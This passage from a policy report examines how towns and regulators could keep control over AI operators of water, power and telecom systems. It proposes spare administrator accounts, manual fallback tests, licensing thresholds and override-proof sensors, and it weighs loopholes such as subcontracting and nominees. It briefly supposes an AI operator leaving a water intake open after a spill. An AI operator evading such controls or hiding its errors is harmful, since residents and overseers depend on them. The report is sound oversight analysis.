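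Manual controls have helped in a real emergency. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control systems of three distribution companies. The companies had workers who knew how to close the breakers by hand, and restored power within hours largely by sending these workers to the substations. For the town, keeping an engineer on duty around the clock would cost €300,000 a year in salaries (five at €60,000), almost a third of a €1 million operating contract.

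Regular rehearsals would be cheaper. Four times a year, the town could disconnect the AI for a day and bring in three experienced engineers to run the plant. At €1,000 per engineer per day, that would cost €12,000 a year. The town would learn how long the handover took and whether the manual valves still turned, but not much about a takeover during a flood. The rehearsals could also interrupt the supply.

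A cap on the termination fee keeps the cost of leaving predictable. The US federal government can end most of its contracts "for convenience", meaning without proving a breach. It generally pays for work already done and the costs of stopping, but not for the contractor's expected future profits. The town could use a similar formula. If the operator spent €1 million on setting up a ten-year contract, the fee might fall by €100,000 each year, to €400,000 after the sixth. Operators would probably charge more to cover the risk. A cap would make a claim like LUMA's $4.5 billion much harder to bring, though the town would still need to find a new operator.

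The town could pay a second operator to keep a copy of the manuals, follow the plant's readings and take part in rehearsals. A retainer of 5% of the contract would cost €50,000 a year, and several towns could share it. The second operator should use a different AI model and would need a legal duty to come when called, since a company with retainers from fifty towns may be able to help only two of them at once.

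### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration written for this report. Its thresholds are round numbers chosen to make the examples clear, though 300 megawatts is also the UK bill's threshold for large load controllers.

1. The rule applies to any party, human or AI, that can change or stop the supply of electricity, water or telecom services from equipment it doesn't own. Commands, software updates and advice that the owner's staff follow without checking all count.
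2. A party's size is the total number of people or megawatts that it and its affiliates could affect at once, across all clients. A battery counts twice, because it can switch from charging to discharging.
3. Above 5,000 people or 5 megawatts, the operator must ensure that each owner holds an administrator account the operator can't remove. Someone independent of the operator must be able to keep the service safe for 72 hours, and must prove it in a yearly test.
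4. Above 500,000 people or 300 megawatts, the operator needs a licence. It must give the regulator a list of its clients, its subcontractors and the AI models it uses.
5. No operator may exceed 2 million people or 1,000 megawatts unless its own staff can keep the service safe with its AI switched off.

The table applies this rule to four contracts. It assumes the town has 20,000 people, each battery has a capacity of 50 megawatts, and the telecom MSP serves 5 million people. The pump-repair firm works for 40 towns of 20,000 people each but has only three crews.

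| Contract | Size under the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run waterworks | 20,000 people | Account and yearly test; no licence |
| Battery optimiser with 60 clients | 6,000 MW | Licence; staff must be able to manage without AI |
| Telecom MSP that uses AI agents | 5 million people | Licence; staff must be able to manage without AI |
| Pump-repair firm | 60,000 people | Account and yearly test; no licence |

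The rule would help the town dismiss its AI operator, and would stop an AI person with no staff from running more than 100 towns of the same size. But it would do too little to protect the town from a mistake that nobody notices. If the AI person left the intake open after a solvent spill, an engineer with a spare password could be asleep and not know to step in. The town would also need a solvent sensor that closed the valve automatically and that the operator could not override remotely.

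The battery optimiser would probably pass the staff test easily, because its employees could put the batteries on a fixed schedule or leave them idle. The main danger is a command that reverses all sixty at once. A limit in each battery's own controller could spread any remotely ordered change over ten minutes, so a 6,000-megawatt swing would reach the grid at 600 megawatts a minute. Each battery could still respond instantly to a frequency drop it measured itself. The illustrative rule would require the optimiser to have a licence but would not require this limit, which is the most useful protection.

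The rule fits the telecom MSP better. If the MSP had replaced most of its engineers with AI agents, the staff test would show whether the remaining engineers could still run the network. But the rule covers only the ability to change or stop a service, so it would not address a contractor that could listen to calls, as Capgemini warned Huawei could do at KPN. It also treats all users alike, although a fault that blocks only emergency calls may be worse than one that slows everyone's internet connection.

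The rule is far too broad for the pump-repair firm. A mechanic with a spanner can stop a pump, so each town would have to prove every year that it could survive for three days without the firm. Exempting work that the owner authorises one job at a time and can supervise would solve this. The exemption should end if the firm fits the pumps with devices that let it stop them remotely, because it could then affect all 40 towns, or 800,000 people, at once. The firm would then need a licence, even though its contracts still described it as a repair firm.

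### Subcontractors, split contracts and nominees

A contractor might try to avoid the rule by signing the contract itself and letting an AI person do the work. The illustrative rule covers any party able to affect the supply, so the AI person would count as an operator even without a contract with the town. The regulator would still have to find the AI person. Airtel's technology director didn't always know who was designing his network, and a small town would know less. The regulator could compare the list of subcontractors with the accounts on the control system, which would at least expose any undeclared login.

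Splitting the work is harder to prevent. One company might treat the water, another run the pumps and a third monitor the alarms, each with fewer clients than the threshold. Counting affiliates together would deal with companies with the same owner, but not with independent companies that rent the same AI model. These have no common owner who could order every pump to stop, but a hidden fault in the model could still affect them all. Treating every user of a popular model as one operator would be excessive. The duty to report models only partly fills this gap, because it applies only to licensed operators. Extending it to smaller operators would let the regulator see how many waterworks depend on one model and tell them to install risky updates at different times.

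A human nominee could sign the contract and approve every dose that the AI person recommended. This might evade a rule that covered only AI persons, but it would gain little here, because humans face the same thresholds and the nominee would have to pass the staff test. The limit is weaker when the AI person only gives advice, because the town's engineers might accept every recommendation without checking it. Airports test for this kind of inattention by adding false images of weapons to the X-ray screens that security staff watch. The town could occasionally insert a harmful dose into the list of recommendations, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching the pump.

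### Utilities that cannot run themselves

A rule requiring towns to keep their own engineers would often be hardest on those that most need an outside operator. A village of 500 people might have one part-time employee and no prospect of finding another. Under such a rule, it might have to raise water bills sharply or give up its operator and run the plant badly.

Neighbouring towns could share a backup team. Most American states already have networks through which water utilities lend each other workers and equipment in an emergency. If thirty towns shared a five-person team that cost €300,000 a year, each would pay €10,000. But if the same AI system ran all thirty waterworks and failed everywhere at once, five people couldn't replace it. The towns would need a larger team, or partners that use different operators.

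Any exemption for small utilities should also depend on the operator's total size. An AI person running the water systems of a thousand villages of 500 people would control the water of half a million, and exempting each village would exempt the whole business. Above the threshold, the illustrative rule makes the operator, instead of the village, responsible for arranging backup. Operators would pass much of the cost on in their fees, but one with a thousand clients can organise an emergency team far more easily than a village clerk can.

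Under the UK's appliance proposals, the government could exempt small operators from the licence if they hold a basic cybersecurity certificate. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero warns that Ofgem might have limited ability to check whether they continued to comply. For a small waterworks, the equivalent condition could be keeping a spare administrator account and completing one manual shutdown a year, which an inspector could watch in an afternoon.
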